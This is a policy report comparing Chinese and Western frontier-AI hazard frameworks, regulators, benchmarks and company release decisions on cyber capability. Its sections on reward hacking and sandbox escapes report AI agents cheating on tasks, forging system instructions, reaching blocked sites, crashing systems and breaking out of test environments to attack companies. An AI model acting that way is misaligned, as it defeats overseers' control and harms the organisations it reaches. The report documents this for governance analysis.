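The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids material that many other governments restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.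 Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms.

TC260 made these duties testable for companies. It published a technical document on basic security requirements in February 2024. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in training data and model outputs.

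| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
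| Failure to meet the needs of special services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers, for example on medical matters |

The 2024 document sets pass marks for models and their training data. A provider tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. A provider should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. The national standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use these requirements when they review a service for registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to meet them.

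China therefore sets numerical thresholds for content harms, but the framework gives none for weapons, hacking or loss of control. None of the 31 items specifically covers a model that helps someone build a weapon or evades its operator.

The same method would not work well for those hazards. A provider can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or politically embarrassing answers, but even one complete answer about a pathogen could be too many. To extend the rules to severe hazards, regulators would need to test what a model can do, whether or not it usually refuses, because adding a few items to the list would not be enough.

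### CAICT's ranking and its new benchmark

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, does some of the testing that TC260's framework calls for. It also plays a large part in national standards and safety evaluations. Its main audience is industry. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT argues that companies urgently need a comprehensive framework for action on AI safety.

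CAICT released a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the report suggests ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology that would cause it. CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to self-awareness and loss of control from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most tasks). The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and judged the technology to be immature. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are common and the technology is mature, although the harm is relatively small.

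A regulator with a limited budget might find CAICT's ranking reasonable, but it depends heavily on the method. OpenAI selects harms for its list by severity and prepares for them before a model can cause them. CAICT lets low likelihood and immature technology offset even very high severity, so a catastrophe that depends on future models will almost always rank below a common nuisance. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, which reduces the danger of reacting too late.

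The estimate of likelihood already looks dated. In 2026, agents broke out of test environments and attacked real companies, which suggests that a partial loss of control can happen well before artificial general intelligence arrives. These events do not refute the ranking, because the agents were not the self-aware systems CAICT had in mind.

The report's treatment of other frontier hazards was patchy. CAICT divided frontier risks into self-awareness and resistance to alignment. As evidence of self-awareness, it cited agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. This is poor evidence, because machines can exchange data in a special format without being aware of anything. AI Safety in China called it surprising that the report did not discuss CBRN weapons, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

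CAICT paid more attention to content. It observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's 2025 work includes a section on information pollution, according to the newsletter ChinAI, which translated part of the work. As evidence, CAICT cited Jinri Toutiao's report for 2024, in which the news platform said it had blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content.

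CAICT's tests had become narrower by then. ChinAI reports that the first version of its safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for desire for power and hostility to humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025 published results only on hallucination. CAICT later added tests of coding models and rated most of the models medium risk.

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which is state-backed. It kept the older tests of content, resistance to attacks and applications, and added three areas: frontier safety, safety in particular settings such as energy and finance, and the safety of agents. Frontier safety includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. Less than three months earlier, loss of control had been a medium-to-low priority.

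CAICT's view of the risk may not have changed with the benchmark, because it was already advising monitoring in November. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and it was unclear when it would test models for all the frontier risks. Until CAICT publishes those results, the new categories show only what it considers worth testing, not what it has learned about any model.

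### What Xi Jinping meant by loss of control

Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in July 2026, in his keynote address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. He gave a similar warning in January, at a study session for the Communist Party's leadership, but about future technologies in general.

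The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is related to *kekong*, or "controllable", an old term in Chinese AI policy. Arcesati notes that *kekong* may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. A model could be uncontrollable in the political sense because it criticises the party, or in the technical sense because it ignores a command to shut down, and these are different engineering problems.

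Arcesati thinks that Xi probably meant AI systems that go wrong, but she doubts that his speech or other signals show concern about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. She reads an essay published a day before the speech, in the party's main theoretical journal, as leaning towards a broader definition of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. People could lose control in this sense if they gradually stopped making decisions for themselves, even if every AI system worked as instructed. The Shanghai framework calls something similar passive loss of control.

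Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks. Arcesati thinks this may mean he worries about safety flaws in model design. This is weak evidence, because the terms match the names of two of TC260's three risk classes. TC260's inherent risks include disobedient models, but also bad data labels and export controls, so an official could use the terms without any particular view on alignment. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman used both terms in September when journalists asked him about warnings from American AI researchers.

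Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, puts more weight on how prominently Xi raised AI safety in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end of a speech, if at all. Xi also called for an early-warning system. Lu thinks Beijing has a reason to engage with other countries' concerns now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, though she leaves open whether its motive is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers can publish.

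Regulators have been more specific than Xi. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. Outlook India reports that their policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the power to make final decisions. Together with clause 2.1.1(d), this shows that Chinese regulators worry about models that act against their instructions, whatever else the party means by control. The agencies have also begun work on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the world's first. To enforce it, regulators would need a more exact definition of loss of control than Xi's speech or TC260's framework provides.

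## Hazards that Chinese AI companies act on

None of eight leading Chinese developers (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu) appears to have published a frontier safety framework as of December 2026. Some have still delayed or weakened a model because it was too good at hacking. Without published frameworks, outsiders have to use release decisions, technical papers and independent tests to infer which hazards these companies take seriously.

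### Eight companies without a framework

The evidence is strongest for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, none of the three had published a framework. The index doesn't grade the other five companies, but METR's December 2025 list of developers with frameworks included no Chinese company.

Z.ai has the least excuse for not publishing a framework, because the company, then called Zhipu, promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. By December 2026 it was 22 months late.

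A company without such a document may still test its models, and Chinese developers do a lot of testing for regulators. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 companies held up models for three to six months while regulators worked out the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, but companies still have to run many tests and submit the results. Sheehan says they spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. A company may also test whether its models help with weapons or hacking and keep the results private, but then outsiders can't check how well it tested.

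The index gives Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for safety frameworks, though neither has one. The Future of Life Institute attributes these ratings largely to Chinese regulation, but also credits some of the companies' own work. Z.ai has procedures for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from its internal use of models. Alibaba has safety staff on the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team, and it publishes more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

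Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- on current harms, which include privacy, watermarking and scores on standard safety tests. Meta got a D- and xAI an F, although both have published detailed frameworks. A framework is therefore a poor guide to how a company handles current harms. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The commitments of December 2024

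In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort, and the ministry's think tank CAICT announced it. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, lists DeepSeek as a signatory and reports that 16 of the 17 companies had not made such promises before. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, must therefore have signed both sets of commitments.

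Signatories promise to look for severe threats through red-teaming, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. They also promise suitable safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul commitments don't specifically address.

The commitments let companies choose which hazards to test for. Singer's comparison mentions no specific danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, that they must cover. The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul one on data and critical infrastructure security, but a company could presumably meet much of that part by protecting its own systems, without checking whether its model could help someone attack another organisation.

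The Seoul text doesn't list hazards either, but it requires thresholds for severe risks, which the Chinese commitments lack. If red-teamers found that a model could plan an attack on a power grid, the company would have kept its promise to look for severe threats, but no stated threshold would require it to delay the release.

Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to show companies that it welcomed AI. This is plausible but hard to confirm. The Seoul organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer finds that the wording of the Chinese commitments is sometimes identical to theirs, so a lack of contact is not the explanation.

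The commitments could still lead to firmer rules. The same alliance produced recommendations and a pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

The clearest case of a Chinese company acting on a severe hazard is Z.ai's decision to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, the parameters that let anyone run and alter a model on their own computers. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

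Z.ai had trained for part of this ability. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed the improvement to later training. In that training, the model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments and earned rewards for finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's skill at exploiting flaws then grew more than Z.ai had intended.

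Z.ai published its own results on two tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Not given | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Not given | 32.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 83.8% | 78.0% |
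| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best American models in the table at finding flaws, but well behind them at exploiting them.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, tested and strengthened its safeguards, and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The delay applied only to the weights, since customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's servers. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the main model's. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the main model's weights followed in August.

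Z.ai is not known to have applied any written threshold. It had no framework and did not announce a score or ability that would have made it withhold the weights permanently. It also set the length of the delay before it had finished the evaluation, which suggests that it meant to use the two weeks to prepare for the release rather than to decide whether to go ahead.

The decision would have been harder to justify under OpenAI's framework. GLM-5.3 might well have reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, in which case Z.ai would have needed strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Z.ai could provide those safeguards on its own servers but not with downloadable weights, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights.

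Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and had some evidence. It claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. Tight restrictions meant to stop attackers can also keep victims from getting help.

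Others thought the danger outweighed the benefit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch when he warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably make the threat considerably worse. The warning isn't wrong just because OpenAI sells a competing closed model.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites some reassuring evidence about open-weight models. In July, American and British government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best proprietary models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 scored 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, so K3's failure is weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do.

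Z.ai used to list flaws it had found on a public website, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that Z.ai later removed the list and now says it will publish findings through state vulnerability databases. Z.ai may have had little choice, because China regulates how companies disclose such flaws, but outsiders have lost a way to check what its models can do.

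### Moonshot removes training material

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Its researchers had noticed cybersecurity material in both the text used midway through training and the environments in which a model learns by trial and reward. They removed this material but kept ordinary programming tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

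Data filtering has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because training away a refusal takes less work than teaching a model something it never learned. Z.ai and Concordia AI named data filtering as a possible safeguard for open-weight models in a September report, a month after Z.ai released a model it had deliberately trained on cyber tasks.

Moonshot tested the effect of the filtering with an internal benchmark, in which models find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The previous model had scored only 33%, as Colville points out in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, so the score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the increase. Moonshot concluded that better programming data had also made the model better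 at hacking, which means that a company could filter out all explicit training material on cyberattacks and still produce a model that is good at them.

Nobody has independently verified Moonshot's figures, but Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks. It also noted that K3.1 Pro, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, never refused a question on safety grounds. Moonshot released the weights on 5 November.

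Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This limit would rule out an open-weight model that was better at hacking than every other model. None of the other seven companies is known to have come closer to a public threshold.

Moonshot's comparison with the strongest existing models can miss the help a new model gives attackers. K3.1 Pro was only three percentage points behind Mythos 5 on one important benchmark, but Anthropic makes organisations register before they can use its most capable hacking models. A criminal who can't get access to Mythos 5 therefore gains a great deal from a free model that is nearly as good. Moonshot's limit also rises whenever a competitor builds a stronger model. A better test of uplift would compare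 the new weights with what an attacker could already download.

Moonshot responds that defenders need these tools too. It argues that open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems, and that a few companies should not control the best defences. This is a serious argument, particularly for organisations that could never get on an American company's list of approved users. But it depends on defenders finding and repairing flaws faster than attackers can use them, and Moonshot has not shown that they can.

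### Tencent, Alibaba and the export rules

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Ding and Anderson also list Alibaba among the companies whose recent models have weaker offensive abilities. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. Withholding the weights makes misuse easier to control, but a company that sells access to its models also has a commercial reason to keep them closed.

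These decisions came as the Chinese government was tightening its own rules. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find security flaws. Models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. A company that publishes its models' weights exports them to everyone, so it has a reason to make those models less useful to attackers.

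The ministry's draft probably isn't the whole explanation. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared. Moonshot announced its filtering about a week after the draft, far too soon to have filtered the data and trained a model of that size in response. Moonshot may have known what was coming or reached the same conclusion as the government on its own. Tencent decided later, so the draft could have influenced it more directly.

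DeepSeek has done less. At a conference in November, one of its researchers accepted that open release can amplify safety problems and said the company was exploring whether to restrict some capabilities. In Colville's account, he did not say which ones. The matter is fairly urgent because the security company CrowdStrike says hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

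### Models that cheat

The companies' 2026 technical papers are more informative about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task properly. For example, an agent asked to fix a program may search the internet for the published solution and copy it. OpenAI blamed reward hacking for the Hugging Face attack.

Colville compared what Chinese developers disclose:

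- DeepSeek gave the most detail. Its model reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after the company had blocked other routes to it. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Z.ai, like the phone maker Xiaomi, reported agents that used the network access in their test environments to look for answers elsewhere.
- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, because more capable agents explore more aggressively. It did not mention the model's tendency to look for answers outside the test.
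- Alibaba's Qwen team argued in June that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal, and that no patch will remove it.
- MiniMax described cheating in mathematical proofs and in training for realistic chatbots, but did not write about agents leaving their test environments.

In late September Alibaba also published a comparison of models from four developers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox to find answers. Alibaba had an interest in a competitor's poor result, but it also reported that its own Qwen3.8 made such attempts. It did not measure how many attempts succeeded.

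None of the papers describes a model that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or damaged another organisation's systems, and Colville knew of no outside evidence that one had. Ding and Anderson later reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies. Both accounts can be true if the institute's environment was not properly secured.

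The lack of public reports of serious incidents in China is hard to interpret. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. US federal law doesn't generally require companies to disclose incidents publicly either, but in the OpenAI case the public first heard from the victim, Hugging Face. Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to speak out, so the public might never learn of a similar incident in China.

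### Which hazards recur

The table counts only public actions and disclosures. "None known" does not mean that a company ignores the hazard.

| Company | Cyber offence | Reward hacking | Other severe hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 | Disclosed | Co-wrote guidance on open-weight models |
| Moonshot | Removed cyber material from training; stated a loose limit | Disclosed in part | None known |
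| Alibaba | Reduced offensive ability | Disclosed, with a comparison of models | None known |
| Tencent | Reduced cyber functions in Hy4 | None known | A warning about biology |
| DeepSeek | None known, but is exploring limits on some capabilities | Disclosed in most detail | None known |
| MiniMax | None known | Disclosed in part | None known |
| ByteDance | None known | None known | None known |
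| Baidu | None known | None known | None known |

Four of the eight companies have acted on cyber offence, and five have written about reward hacking. The table omits content harms, which would appear in every row because of China's binding rules. ByteDance may have more to report soon because it has a new safety department, which *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026.

Biological weapons barely feature among these hazards. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold at which they could do real harm. He did not describe a test or a safeguard, so Tencent has only named this hazard. None of the eight companies is known to have delayed or altered a model because of the information the model could give about pathogens.

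Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that his company's goal is superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own intelligence. Z.ai has not published a threshold for the dangers of automating AI research, although OpenAI, which also pursues such automation, has thresholds for them.

### CAICT's tests

In July 2025, CAICT released ratings for 15 coding models from three companies: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives the results:

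| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were at medium or high risk. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber offence. That finding concerns whether a model helps when someone asks for an attack. The ratings don't rank models by hacking ability, since a weak model that never refuses could do worse than a strong one that usually refuses.

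CAICT withheld the models' names in most of its reported results, so a customer choosing between two Qwen models could learn that some models were high risk but not which ones. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it also removes most of the commercial pressure to improve.

Some of CAICT's other results concern content. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found that the reasoning touched on sensitive categories in 6% of cases. CAICT called this a new type of content risk, presumably because a check on the final answer alone would miss it. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to provoke it. Without the starting figure, this could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

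CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect a bad result can choose not to take part.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, without needing the companies to volunteer. It calculates risk indices for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first Chinese platform of its kind to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform leaves out manipulation and AI research automation, so it is narrower than the Shanghai framework that Concordia AI helped to write.

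The platform's first edition, in 2025, reported that the indices had risen sharply in all four areas over the previous year. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By 12 August, after the platform moved to version 2.0, Concordia AI was reporting in its own publication, AI Safety in China, that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

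The risk index can rise sharply even as safeguards improve, if models' abilities grow faster than their protection. But Concordia AI changed the platform between the two reports, so some of the rise may come from new tests or a new way of calculating the index. The index measures how models perform in tests and leaves out how many people want to misuse them, so a severalfold rise doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become several times more likely.

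Concordia AI can apply the same tests to American and Chinese models, so its platform is more useful for comparing them than a company's own report. However, Concordia is not fully independent, since it also writes safety guidance with Z.ai. Developers don't have to follow its thresholds.

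## The hazard lists side by side

The table compares 17 documents. "Threshold", "named" and "excluded" are short for "has a threshold", "named only" and "excluded with a reason". Where a document gives the four types of CBRN weapon different statuses, the letters B, C, N and R show which weapons each status covers. The eight leading Chinese AI companies have no rows because none appears to have published a framework. Anthropic has no row because the independent surveys discussed below describe a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

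| Document and date | Author | CBRN | Cyber offence | Autonomous replication | AI research automation | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Content and social-stability harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, April 2025 | Company, US | Threshold (B, C); watched (N, R) | Threshold | Watched | Threshold | Watched | Excluded | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Company, US | Threshold (B, C); watched (N, R) | Threshold | Named | Threshold | Threshold | Watched | Absent |
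| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Company, US | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
| Meta, April 2026 | Company, US | Threshold (B, C); watched (N, R) | Threshold | Watched | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Company, US | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Watched | Watched | Excluded |
| xAI, June 2026 | Company, US | Watched | Watched | Named | Absent | Watched | Named | Absent |
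| Amazon, February 2025 | Company, US | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Company, US | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Named |
| G42, February 2025 | Company, UAE | Threshold (B); named (C, N, R) | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| NAVER, June 2024 (probably replaced) | Company, South Korea | Threshold (B, C); absent (N, R) | Watched | Absent | Absent | Watched | Absent | Watched |
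| NAVER, version 2.0, July 2026 | Company, South Korea | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Threshold |
| LG, K-AUT, February 2026 | Company, South Korea | Watched | Watched | Watched | Watched | Watched | Watched | Watched |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 (version 2.0 by November 2026) | Laboratory, China | Threshold (B, C); absent (N, R) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
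| TC260, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | State, China | Named (B, C, N); absent (R) | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| TC260, security requirements for generative AI, February 2024 and November 2025 | State, China | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Threshold |
| SB 53, January 2026 | State, California | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent |
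| EU code of practice, July 2025 | State, EU | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent |

### Thresholds across countries

Biological weapons and cyber offence are the most widely covered hazards. Five American companies, G42 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory set thresholds for both. NAVER had a loose threshold for biological and chemical weapons in 2024, but left weapons and hacking out of its 2026 framework.

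AI research automation, loss of control and manipulation also have thresholds in both the United States and China, but the Chinese thresholds all come from the Shanghai framework, which no developer is known to have adopted. Without it, every threshold for these hazards would be American. The overlap on research automation is also smaller than it appears, because the Shanghai laboratory tests for hidden goals, not skill at AI research.

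In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found a similar gap between the laboratory and the rest of Chinese AI. The laboratory's evaluation methods resembled American and British ones, while Chinese labs in general had not systematically tested for dangerous capabilities, though they acknowledged the need to.

Only American companies (Google, Microsoft and Amazon) set thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, each as part of CBRN. Elsewhere, LG has test questions on CBRN weapons, G42 and the EU only name all four types, and TC260 names nuclear weapons but not radiological ones. LG's list is so long that no hazard is named without thresholds or tests in every framework outside the United States, but these weapons come closest.

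The table's only threshold for autonomous replication comes from a Chinese framework, though Magic's might also qualify. METR quotes a passage in which Magic gives "illustrative" capability levels for replication and the other threats it covers, and promises detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

Every column includes at least one non-state document. NAVER, LG, G42 and NVIDIA all mention discrimination or other content harms, and LG even lists incitement of social unrest. Within the seven categories, only the protection of an official ideology is exclusive to state documents, all of them Chinese. TC260's complaint about export controls also appears only in a state document, but it falls outside the categories.

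### Cells that careful readers could dispute

NVIDIA's row is the most debatable. NVIDIA sorts models into five risk levels, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al.). A model at the fourth level needs a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval, and one at the fifth needs an independent committee's approval. The table doesn't mark NVIDIA's named hazards as having thresholds, because none of these levels is specific to a hazard. But the levels do trigger new measures, so a reader could count them as thresholds for every hazard NVIDIA names. On that reading, an American company would have a threshold for discrimination.

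xAI's row is also open to dispute. METR counts xAI among nine companies with capability thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues describe its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. But Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then, xAI's Grok 4 model had already exceeded the draft's limits for cyber offence. In its 2026 framework, xAI refers to risk tiers without giving any, so "watched" seems fairer.

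METR leaves NAVER out of its nine, while the table gives NAVER's 2024 framework a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, because the two define a threshold differently. NAVER said it would not release systems above a certain level of risk, but never described the capabilities that would put a system above that level. If a threshold must include a measure of capability, there is no Korean threshold for weapons.

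For G42's framework, METR lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, while Bengio and colleagues also list "Autonomous operation and advanced manipulation". G42 called autonomous operation and advanced manipulation potential future additions, so the label "named" is a compromise between the two surveys.

California and the EU require developers to define thresholds but let them choose the levels. The table marks the California and EU hazards as "named" because the status records what each document itself sets. A reader more interested in practical effects could give most of these cells a higher status, especially the EU's, because its tiers must be measurable.

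Google's entries for research automation and loss of control depend on whether the two are counted as separate hazards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, notes that Google merged its misalignment and research domains. Counting the merged domain as one hazard would leave one threshold in the table instead of two.

Two table cells for the Chinese frameworks are based partly on older versions. TC260's weapons entry comes from version 2.0, and the Shanghai laboratory's chemical threshold comes from its 2025 tests.

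None of these disputes affects the thresholds for biological weapons and cyber offence in the United States, the UAE and China.

### A model that finds unknown software flaws

Suppose a developer has built a model that can, without help, find a previously unknown flaw in the source code of a well-protected web server and write a working exploit for it.

OpenAI would probably rate the model High in cybersecurity, because it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The model would need safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Compromising one web server would not be enough for a Critical rating, which requires success against many well-defended systems. In OpenAI's other framework, the model would fall into the second of three tiers for "cyber offense".

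Amazon and Microsoft would probably act too, because a moderately skilled attacker could use the model to do things they couldn't do before. According to Bengio and colleagues, Amazon would not release such a model publicly without appropriate safeguards, and Microsoft would require further review and mitigations. Meta would start with its simple hacking challenges, which this model would presumably pass easily, and then hold back the planned release while it ran harder tests. Google's response is the hardest to predict because it depends on Google's own estimate of the additional harm.

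G42 tracks "Offensive Cybersecurity" but might not act, because its threshold covers only automated attacks and this model leaves the attack to someone else.

Evaluators using the Shanghai framework would have a good chance of catching the model, because one of their tests requires a model to analyse a flaw and then build a working exploit. If they placed it in the yellow zone, they would recommend stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but the developer could ignore those recommendations.

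The other frameworks would require little action. The model fits clause 2.2.3(a) of TC260's framework, which covers attackers who use AI to carry out complex attacks, but the clause doesn't automatically trigger any measure. LG tests how a model answers harmful requests, so a skilled model that refused them would pass. A provider could also meet China's security requirements for generative AI, because none of the 31 risks they list concerns hacking ability. NAVER would review a service built on the model, but it has no risk category for hacking ability itself.

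California's law would make a large developer follow its own framework on cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues say the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer with a vague threshold would therefore face less risk of a fine than one with a precise threshold. In the EU, a signatory would have to assess its model under "cyber offence" and compare the result with its own risk tiers.

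OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is a real example of a stronger model. OpenAI rated it Critical, while CNA reports that the company had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only High. OpenAI still planned to give the new model within weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its access programme for authorised security work. OpenAI also sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A developer may also act without a framework, as Z.ai did when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

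### A model that writes persuasive political messages

Suppose a model can write a hundred thousand messages against a political candidate, each tailored to a particular voter, and experiments show that the messages change how people vote. The messages contain no threats or slurs.

Google would assess the model under "harmful manipulation". The company has developed new tests for this, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). If the model reached the critical level, Google would need safeguards and an approved safety case before releasing it. But a test based on conversations could miss the danger, because these voters never talk to the model.

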